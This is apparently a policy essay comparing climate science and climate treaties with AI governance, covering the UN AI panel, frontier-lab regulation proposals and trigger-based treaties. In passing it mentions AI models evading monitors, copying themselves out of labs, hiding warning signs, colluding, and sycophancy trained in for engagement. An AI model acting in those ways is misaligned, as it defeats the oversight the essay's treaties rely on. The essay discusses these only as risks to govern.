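Approval gives governments a shared text whose findings they can hardly dispute later. It also draws scientists' attention to questions that governments care about. Scientists had done little work on 1.5°C of warming before governments put that figure in the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC for a report on it. The report, published in 2018, made 1.5°C a standard target for research and negotiation. But a government that has approved a finding can still decline to act on it. Two months after approving the report's summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a statement welcoming the report at the annual climate talks.

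Approval also partly makes up for unequal authorship. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments, according to *The Politics of Approval*. Developing countries have used the approval meetings to contest how those authors frame the problem.

However, a text that every government has to accept tends to include only what the most reluctant governments will agree to. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the latest synthesis report, and large emitters and fossil-fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened it.

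The procedure is slow, too. The sixth assessment lasted from 2015 to 2023. The seventh began in 2023, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that by October 2026 governments had failed six times in a row to agree when it should finish. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, explains that some governments want all three working-group reports in 2028, to inform the Paris Agreement's next review of global progress, while others think this is too rushed and would politicise the science. Under all four proposed schedules, only the physical science report would appear before the technical part of that review ends in June 2028. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the schedule again.

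### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may be cautious even before any government sees the text. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They compared earlier IPCC projections with what happened. For example, the 2001 assessment projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

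Their most detailed case is the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC did not trust the models, so it assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at roughly its recent rate, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It stated that this range left out any further acceleration of the ice flow, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres as the upper limit. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

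Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists, including Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. Shanklin thought that many IPCC authors privately expected worse than they wrote. One reason may be that scientists are criticized more for overstating a threat than for understating it. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might form over the Arctic. A mild winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for being too calm.

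The evidence for a general bias is limited, since it covers only a few projections and the IPCC's first assessment overestimated warming. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) suggests that the examples instead reveal a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. This fits the 2007 case well, since the authors left out the part they could not calculate. The effect on the reader is the same under either explanation, but a preference for quantitative reasoning is more worrying for gradual AI harms because researchers have few numbers for them.

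In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and gave the statement low confidence. Hundreds of authors and nearly 200 governments were able to include this frightening possibility once they had an accepted way to label it as uncertain. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* therefore goes too far in claiming that their size makes IPCC assessments "inevitably conservative".

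### A panel that governments appoint but do not edit

The UN panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so any three countries can hold at most six seats, or 15%. The top three countries supply more than twice that share of IPCC summary authors. The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies. Governments discuss the report at an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but do not approve its text.

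The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but choosing the members was more contentious. Minkara (2026) reports that the Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026. The United States objected to the selection process, and an American official said the country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported.

The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work to the panel's. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026.

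| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Hundreds of scientists | About 100 experts | 40 appointed members |
| Role of governments | Review drafts and approve the summary | Comment through advisers, with no veto | Appoint members and discuss the result |
| Interval between reports | Six or seven years | About a year | One year |
| Scope | Climate change | Risks from general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses |

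The safety report discusses slow harm less than it used to. The 2025 edition listed six systemic risks, including the danger that many organisations depend on the same few AI models. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope and kept only two, the risks to the labour market and to human autonomy. The UN panel covers more of the relevant topics, including the concentration of power and the state of public debate.

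Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the safety report for several of its main claims.

### What the preliminary report says about gradual harm

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes several harms that build up over time, including "epistemic erosion", the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. This erosion worsens when politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes and when AI creates a false appearance of public consensus. In experiments the panel cites, additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

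The panel cites a scenario in which AI eventually automates all work. In that scenario, output rises roughly tenfold, but once AI does about 80% of tasks, labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. The panel says that forecasts vary enormously and that no one knows what form the effect on jobs will take.

The most useful evidence for the accumulative pathway comes from a trial at a Turkish school. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints, and some without AI. The chatbot improved results during practice by 48% and the tutor improved them by 127%. But in a later test without AI, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that the students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely avoided this loss, which shows that design can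 make a large difference. If the gradual harm is growing dependence on AI, the trial measured one step of it. It covered only a short period at one school, so it cannot show whether such losses add up over a career.

The panel acknowledges this gap. It says that existing evidence consists of "snapshots" and does not capture "the cumulative trajectory", and that how individual use of AI leads to effects on society is poorly understood. It says less about how different harms combine. It mentions that flaws in AI systems' goals and security can compound each other, and that AI agents could collude or come into conflict, but it does not trace how lost jobs, distrust and cyberattacks might together weaken a society. When it writes of catastrophe, it mostly means malicious use or loss of control over AI, which are closer to the decisive pathway.

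The panel is also barred from military subjects, so it cannot assess military AI. This is an obstacle because war is one of the shocks most likely to turn accumulated weakness into collapse, and AI might increase the danger of war.

### When clear evidence comes too late

The panel warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", an idea it takes from the safety report. They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, acting may no longer help.

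The dilemma is most severe for a sudden catastrophe, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. Evidence of gradual harm accumulates over time, so governments have to decide how much is enough to act on. The IPCC helped them by stating the same conclusion with increasing certainty. In 1995 it said that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It called human responsibility for most of the recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Governments could see that the evidence was getting stronger, and they adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, long before the evidence was conclusive.

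Yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1995 and 2021. Better evidence did not remove the cost of acting on it or the temptation to leave the effort to others. The evidence dilemma is real, but solving it would leave much of the political problem unsolved.

### Independence, haste and responsibility

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Governments ignore the science if they have no involvement, but nobody trusts it if governments interfere too much. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology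 companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Four members cannot dictate a report by 40, and they may understand commercial AI systems better than the others do. But the resolution requires members only to disclose conflicts of interest, not to withdraw from discussions that affect their employers, and it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also invites voluntary funding from companies, although it says contributions should be public.

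Oweke's most practical concern is that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report 17 weeks later, on 1 July, whereas the IPCC's first two reviews alone normally take 16 weeks.

The report is inconsistent in places because it was written in haste. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on economics says that about 60% of American employment was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, which is a different claim and covers only one country. One chapter refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes, while a later one says that experts disagree about whether recent examples involved AI interference. Outside reviewers would probably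 have caught both inconsistencies.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a different criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), which compares official definitions of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included the phrase "human-defined objectives" in its 2019 definition but dropped it in 2023. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning who builds them or what for. He thinks these omissions steer policy towards what AI can do and away from the people who decide how it works.

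The criticism is fair when applied to the definition and some other passages. For instance, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, although companies trained them on ratings from people who liked flattery. The criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, which says that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms" and that persuasion by AI results from design choices. Salvaggio quotes a similar passage himself. It would also be inaccurate to describe AI agents as being as passive as carbon dioxide. But a slow harm has no single event to investigate, so unless a report connects the harm to particular decisions, it can easily look as if nobody caused it.

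The IPCC cut its graphs of emissions by income group because governments objected. The UN panel left developers out of its definition even though no government edited the text. Independence protects a report from government pressure, but its authors still have to choose to write about responsibility.

### What the panel could borrow from the IPCC

Of the IPCC's methods, the confidence scale would transfer best to the AI panel, because authors can judge the quality and agreement of evidence even where they cannot calculate a probability. The AI panel's headline that AI "can erode the shared reality" is true whether the danger is slight or overwhelming. If the panel had been required to attach a confidence level to each claim about elections, its members would have noticed that two chapters disagreed. Readers could also check in later years whether the level had changed.

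The IPCC's practice of open review would also work for the UN panel on AI. A yearly schedule has room for one eight-week round of review, after which the panel could publish the comments and answers. The thematic briefs it can issue between reports could have a shorter round.

The IPCC's line-by-line approval would work badly for the UN panel on AI. The United States and China could each object to sentences about their own companies, and negotiating a yearly report could take most of the year. The benefit would also be smaller, because companies make many of the important decisions and would not be bound by what governments had approved. Governments could instead reply in writing to the panel's main findings before each Global Dialogue, which would give them a reason to read the report but no chance to weaken it.

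It is less clear whether the panel shares the climate scientists' bias towards calm. Its co-chair Maria Ressa did not play down the danger when she said in a United Nations statement (2026) that the risks "to our species" were too high. The bias could still affect how the panel reports slow harms if it leaves out what nobody can calculate, as the IPCC did in 2007. The panel could guard against this as the IPCC did in 2021, by describing a severe but uncertain outcome and stating which steps have evidence behind them.

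### Yearly reports and the data companies hold

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has promised its next annual report in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Because AI changes quickly, a yearly report suits it better than the IPCC's seven-year cycle, but frequent reports do not by themselves reveal slow harm.

Suppose that each year a survey asks a new sample of 1,000 people to do a task without AI, and that the true success rate falls from 60% by one percentage point a year. Two surveys can easily differ by up to 4.3 points through chance alone, so a panel that compared each year with the last would usually report no clear change. The fall would exceed that margin only when the surveys were about five years apart, and by then every original member's term would have ended. The IPCC can assess slow change because scientists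 have measured carbon dioxide in the same way since 1958, and the length of its assessment cycle has little to do with it. The UN panel would need to repeat a fixed set of measurements, even in years when they seemed uninteresting.

Researchers can make some of these measurements without help from AI companies. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. In examinations without the aid, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall, but researchers could repeat the comparison every year in many hospitals.

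AI companies hold the best records of most everyday AI use. They know how often users return, which tasks users hand over completely, and whether users correct the answers less over time. They also know how changes to a chatbot affect the time people spend with it, and they have internal safety tests and reports of failures. The panel notes that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that no provider publishes user numbers comparable across platforms. It calls for giving statistical agencies more access to company data while protecting users' privacy.

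The IPCC also depends on other people's measurements, but most of those are public and no oil company controls them. The UN panel has no power to demand records from AI companies. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that opens in September 2027, and could then ask companies for a standard set of yearly figures on use and failures. Only national or regional laws could force companies to provide these figures, and many of the largest AI companies are in the United States, whose government objected to the panel.

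## The ozone, Kyoto and Paris agreements

Governments use treaties to oblige countries to act, because the UN panel's reports are not binding. Three of these treaties deal with gases in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 almost ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for some countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every country to set its own. Their results differ greatly, for reasons that are relevant to the AI agreements that politicians and companies proposed in 2026.

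### How the Montreal Protocol ended CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in fridges, spray cans and foam. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

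The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Developing countries had until 2010. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty bans. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

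The small number of CFC producers helped, because governments could negotiate with them and count the chemicals as they left the factory. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

Substitutes helped too, but most were not yet on sale when negotiations began. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could supply them in about five years if rules created a market. The treaty was therefore partly responsible for the substitutes that made it affordable. Its modest first target gave companies a reason to invest, and governments tightened that target as alternatives arrived.

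The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs, and later many products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Each new member shrank the market open to the rest. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the ban made joining more attractive as membership grew. In 1990, members also agreed on a fund, which has since received more than $4 billion, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help.

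The United States had an unusually strong incentive to join. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancers. The agency estimated a benefit of $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted.

### Kyoto and the emitters it left out

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, from 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

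Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, blames much of the failure on China's exemption, which made American politicians unwilling to restrict their own industry while China could burn coal without limit. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement with such an exemption before the Kyoto talks began. The economics were also far worse than for ozone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in 2007, using an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later research has put climate damage higher, but no plausible correction would bring Kyoto's ratio of benefits to costs close to Montreal's.

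Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in a 2016 study of the final Kyoto accounts that nine of the 36 countries that took part throughout had emitted more than their limit, but that all nine complied by obtaining credits from abroad. Perlo's statement that many countries missed their targets is therefore true only of their domestic emissions. Together, the 36 countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, mostly because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed after 1990, which would have happened without a treaty.

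Kyoto was therefore weakened more by how few emissions it covered than by countries breaking their commitments. By 2010 the countries with binding limits produced only about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A 5% cut in a quarter of emissions lowers the total by 1.25%. If the other three-quarters grow by 3% a year, that growth cancels the cut in about seven months. World emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, and China's roughly quadrupled.

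### Paris and the national pledge

The Paris Agreement avoided the dispute over which countries should have emissions limits by letting each country set its own. Every five years, each country must submit a pledge, which should be more ambitious than its last, and governments then review their combined progress. Countries are legally required to submit pledges and report on them, but not to meet them. They face no penalty for missing a target and can leave the agreement, as the United States has done twice.

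| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | Every member, with extra time for poorer ones | Industrialised countries that ratified | Nobody, but every member has to make a pledge |
| Pressure to take part | Trade bans and a fund | Very little | Publicity and regular reviews |
| Result | About 99% of banned substances phased out | Members met their limits while world emissions rose by half | Projected warming down from 3–3.5°C to 2.3–2.5°C if countries keep their pledges |

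The Paris figures come from the UN Environment Programme, which in 2025 put warming this century at 2.8°C under the policies already in place. So about half of the apparent progress depends on promises not yet backed by policy. Submitting pledges is the one thing countries must do, yet only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement Paris caused. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same decade, and governments would have bought many of them anyway. But the pledges gave manufacturers reason to expect that demand would last, so the agreement probably contributed to the falling prices.

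### Sums and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island on which each family builds the sea wall along its own piece of coast. A storm floods the whole island through the lowest stretch of wall, so any family that builds higher than that wastes the effort. Barrett applied this weakest-link idea to treaties in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem because every country had to keep up its defences until the last one, Somalia, was free of the disease in 1977. The climate depends instead on the sum of everyone's efforts. If nine of ten equal emitters stop, emissions fall by 90% and the world gets most of the benefit.

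Damage to the ozone layer also depends on total emissions, so a treaty can tolerate some violations. After 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose by about a quarter, which slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery. Monitoring stations detected the increase, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. A single escape of smallpox from a laboratory could do much more harm than this violation did.

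AI seems to be a weakest-link problem. If nine of ten laboratories show restraint and the tenth builds a system that nobody can control, the restraint of the other nine has not prevented the harm. But this assumes the tenth laboratory is certain to lose control. Suppose instead that each laboratory that continues has the same independent chance of losing control of its system.

| Chance for each laboratory | Risk if all ten continue | Risk if nine stop | Share of the risk removed |
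|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 10% |

When each laboratory is fairly safe, restraint adds up almost exactly as emission cuts do. It is close to worthless only when failure is likely for anyone who tries. The dispute over whether AI needs a worldwide treaty is therefore partly a dispute over how hard it is to make AI safe. (The calculation also leaves out behaviour. The last laboratory might take more care without rivals, or inherit their customers and grow faster.)

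### Which kind is gradual harm?

Most of the harms on the accumulative pathway add up. If nine of ten countries keep their hospital staff able to work without AI, most of the world's hospitals could get through an AI failure. The country that pays for the training also gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that cuts a tonne of carbon dioxide shares the benefit with everyone. Countries should therefore be less tempted to leave the work to others than they are with climate change, although firms within each country still have to compete with rivals that skip precautions.

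Supply is different because customers can switch sellers. If ten companies each sell a chatbot that leaves students dependent on it and nine of them stop, their customers can move to the tenth. Climate economists call this kind of shift leakage. A 2012 comparison of economic models by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues estimated that when only rich countries cut emissions, leakage offsets 5% to 19% of the reduction. In the chatbot example, if each seller caused 10 units of harm and leakage were 12%, the total would fall from 100 to about 21. With 80% leakage, it would fall only to 82. Leakage in AI could easily be that high, because copying a model costs almost nothing and the tenth company needs only enough chips to run it. Models that anyone can download are even harder to restrict, since their developer cannot withdraw them.

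So the harm adds up, but one participant can still make a ban on supplying the harmful product fail. This suggests that treaties on gradual harm should deal mainly with use. A group of willing countries could agree on how public services use AI and gain most of the benefit without waiting for everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points to another reason, arguing that systemic risks spread responsibility across so many actors that ordinary accountability no longer works. But a government can accept a duty to measure and limit its country's dependence on AI before anyone settles who is to blame for it.

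However, the accumulative pathway ends in a shock that spreads, so a collapse in one badly prepared country could damage others that had prepared well. This is a reason to help weak countries prepare, as the Montreal fund did. Hirshleifer's island is too pessimistic a comparison, because a country in good order can send its neighbour electricity or food, while a family's high sea wall does nothing for the family next door.

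### Amodei's plan for frontier laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Commercial incentives, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued, can cause a "race to the bottom". His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law for American companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones:

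- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
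- The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei rejects a general pause. He wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

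The plan shares one of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, a small number of companies to regulate, but it is a national law. The United States took a national approach to ozone in 1978, when it banned CFCs from most spray cans. World CFC production fell for some years, but growth in other uses and other countries then largely offset the decline. The ban still helped, because it gave American manufacturers a reason to want foreign rivals under the same rules. An American AI law might likewise lead American companies to lobby for a treaty.

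Whether a national law is enough depends on the risks in the table above. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the dangers very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He supports most of the plan but would pause AI research and development first and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. His conclusion follows if safety is as difficult as he believes. A domestic law would still be a sensible start, because a government that cannot inspect its own laboratories has little to offer in negotiations over international inspections.

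American export controls on advanced chips slow China down but give it no reason to join an agreement, because they apply whatever it signs. They are AI's closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, since a country without advanced chips struggles to compete, but Montreal's bans ended for any country that joined. Negotiators could offer China some chips in return for inspections, though this would carry a military risk that CFCs never did.

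The plan does fairly little about gradual harm. Its risk assessments cover matters such as alignment, monitoring and security, which mostly concern the decisive pathway. A tax office could still become unable to work without a model that had passed every test.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work "for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had already said in September that product liability, not a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells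 Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A threshold can exempt the smaller company, but the result depends on where it is set. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill that set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold does cover smaller and smaller firms. A higher one, however, could miss capable models trained efficiently.

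California's SB 53 deals with part of this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person ten extra years to comply. That did little harm, because small users added little to the total. Exempting small AI developers is the best answer to Sacks, and it is equally harmless if the danger builds gradually with the number of users. But it could allow a sudden catastrophe if a small developer can build something uncontrollable, or a tool for serious attacks that anyone can download.

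A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. DuPont stood to profit from CFC substitutes and came to support the treaty, which still protected the ozone layer. But suspicion of such supporters is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts what Amodei says about the race to the bottom and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The practical answer is for legislators, not laboratories, to choose the thresholds. Liability alone is not enough, as Amodei says, and it is weakest against gradual harm. A court can compensate someone injured by a faulty product, but nobody can prove which company caused a country's slow loss of skilled clerks.

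### From the White House Accord to the Manchester Compact

AI agreements so far are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei described it as a start. In early December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

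On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on AI that Britain hopes to conclude when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from his office, lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check on developers, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

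Inspectors could verify the reporting and the independent checks. The other two guardrails are results that everyone wants, and a government could claim to have achieved them without changing anything. As announced, the compact has no limits, trade measures or fund, so it looks more like Paris than Montreal. Britain has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. This might give them some expertise, as the Montreal fund gave countries money, though on a smaller scale.

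A Paris-style agreement could still be useful against gradual harm from AI if its pledges were numerical. For example, each government could pledge that a certain share of its hospitals would pass a yearly drill with their AI switched off, and publish the results. Paris works as well as it does partly because anyone can add up the pledges and compare the total with a common goal, which wouldn't be possible with general statements about keeping humans in control.

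The G20 is also a better size than the yearly climate conferences, where nearly 200 countries decide by consensus. Perlo says it took 21 years of these conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and he fears that AI diplomacy will be as slow. The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety policies. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, and Perlo found the mood hostile to regulation. He wants governments to draft binding agreements now, so that a text is ready if the danger becomes clear.

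AI summits lack most of the institutional support that the climate conferences have. The conferences operate under a 1992 treaty, with a permanent secretariat and a duty to report emissions, so a bad year does not end the process. Each AI summit depends on its host, who can change the agenda, and later hosts shifted the focus away from safety. But perhaps a dozen governments matter for frontier AI, and they could reach an agreement without waiting for a summit.

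Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the ozone hole was reported, so international agreements don't have to be slow. Even that pace might be too slow for AI. In August 2024, 28 months before December 2026, no company had yet released a reasoning model.

### The 1.5°C target

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure, which proved useful because it gave researchers something to calculate and campaigners a standard for judging governments. Writing in Second Thoughts, Newman called such targets "rallying cries, not fundamental properties of the Earth's climate system".

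Many people mistook the 1.5°C target for a physical threshold. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay for AI researchers by a career climate advocate, describes how campaigners therefore had to explain that all was not lost when 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C. They hurriedly replaced the target with the message that every fraction of a degree matters.

People misunderstood the 1.5°C limit in two ways. The Paris goal refers to a long-term average, which the IPCC calculates over 20 years, so one year above 1.5°C does not breach it. Perlo himself wrote in 2025 that the previous twelve months had exceeded the limit. There is also no single threshold at 1.5°C where the damage suddenly jumps. Estimates of the main tipping points run from about 1.2°C for coral reefs to around 4°C for the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, with wide margins of error, and much of the damage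 from heat and floods rises without any threshold.

The misreading may nevertheless have helped the target work. In 2012 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people play a game in which everyone lost money unless the group contributed enough to avert a disaster. Groups usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much was enough, but nearly always failed when they knew only a range, because each player hoped that a little less would do. People cooperate better when they know where the threshold is, but if the threshold isn't real, they eventually pass it without the disaster they expected.

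People could make the same mistake about several AI thresholds. *Notes from the other existential risk* mentions artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, and doubts that anyone will be able to name the day when AI becomes dangerous. A limit on computing operations or perplexity could cause similar confusion. The largest models passed the legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and no disaster followed, so someone who thought the threshold marked the start of danger might call it a false alarm. When a government adopts an AI target, it would do well to announce what it will do if the world misses it.

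### A treaty that tightens when warning signs appear

Kemp and colleagues suggest a "tail risk treaty" to prepare for a threshold that nobody can locate. Countries would accept modest commitments now and stronger ones that take effect if early-warning indicators of abrupt change appear. They describe the idea in one sentence and leave the details open.

This approach is attractive because governments could agree on strict measures while those measures were still hypothetical. It also replaces an unknown threshold with a definite one, which Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests would help. The Montreal Protocol already comes fairly close to this. Scientific panels report regularly to its members, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the controls on listed chemicals for everyone, without each country having to ratify the change.

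A similar agreement on AI would need indicators that several countries could check. For a sudden catastrophe, these might include a model evading its monitors or copying itself outside a laboratory. The United States and China could report such events over the hotline for AI incidents that Amodei mentions, which the White House has arranged with China. For gradual harm, the trigger might be a fall in the share of banks and hospitals that pass a drill in which they operate without AI. The stronger commitment might be to keep a minimum number of trained staff.

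False alarms would be common. Suppose a serious danger emerges in 5% of years, and the warning signs appear in 80% of those years and 10% of the others. The stronger commitments would then begin in 13.5% of years, and about 70% of these alarms would be false. That might be acceptable for temporary measures, such as a 60-day halt to training, but it would soon destroy support for a treaty that shut down whole products.

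Powerful members may also refuse to obey the trigger when it applies to them. The euro countries had agreed to start a penalty procedure against any member whose deficit stayed above 3% of national income, but when France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers suspended the procedure in November 2003. A trigger may also come too late, since the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet may be unavoidable by the time satellites show it collapsing. An AI system that can plan might hide the signs that would trigger the treaty. Triggers are more promising for slow harm, because indicators have time to change. Institutions are also much less clever at hiding a staff shortage from the people who depend on them than such an AI system might be at hiding warning signs.

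### Few developers and no cheap substitute

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI might be an easier problem than climate change because it involves a handful of frontier laboratories and one or two dozen states, rather than billions of emitters. In this respect frontier AI resembles CFCs more than carbon dioxide. The advantage may not last, since training is getting cheaper and developers keep publishing models that others can adapt. The advantage also applies only to building AI. Millions of organisations decide how to use it, and those decisions matter most for gradual harm.

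The benefits of AI make restraint harder. The essay says that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, which slightly understates the value of fossil fuels, since they made modern industry possible. The more important difference is that a country can give up coal and get the same electricity from solar panels, but it has no other source of what frontier AI offers.

Newman notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, when he was writing, and that clean energy now often wins on price alone. He doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. If he is right, an AI treaty cannot count on the falling prices that saved the Paris agreement and will have to rely on enforcement for as long as it lasts. He adds that safety measures cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system. That is true of direct spending, but the larger loss from a slowdown would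 be the delay in AI's benefits.

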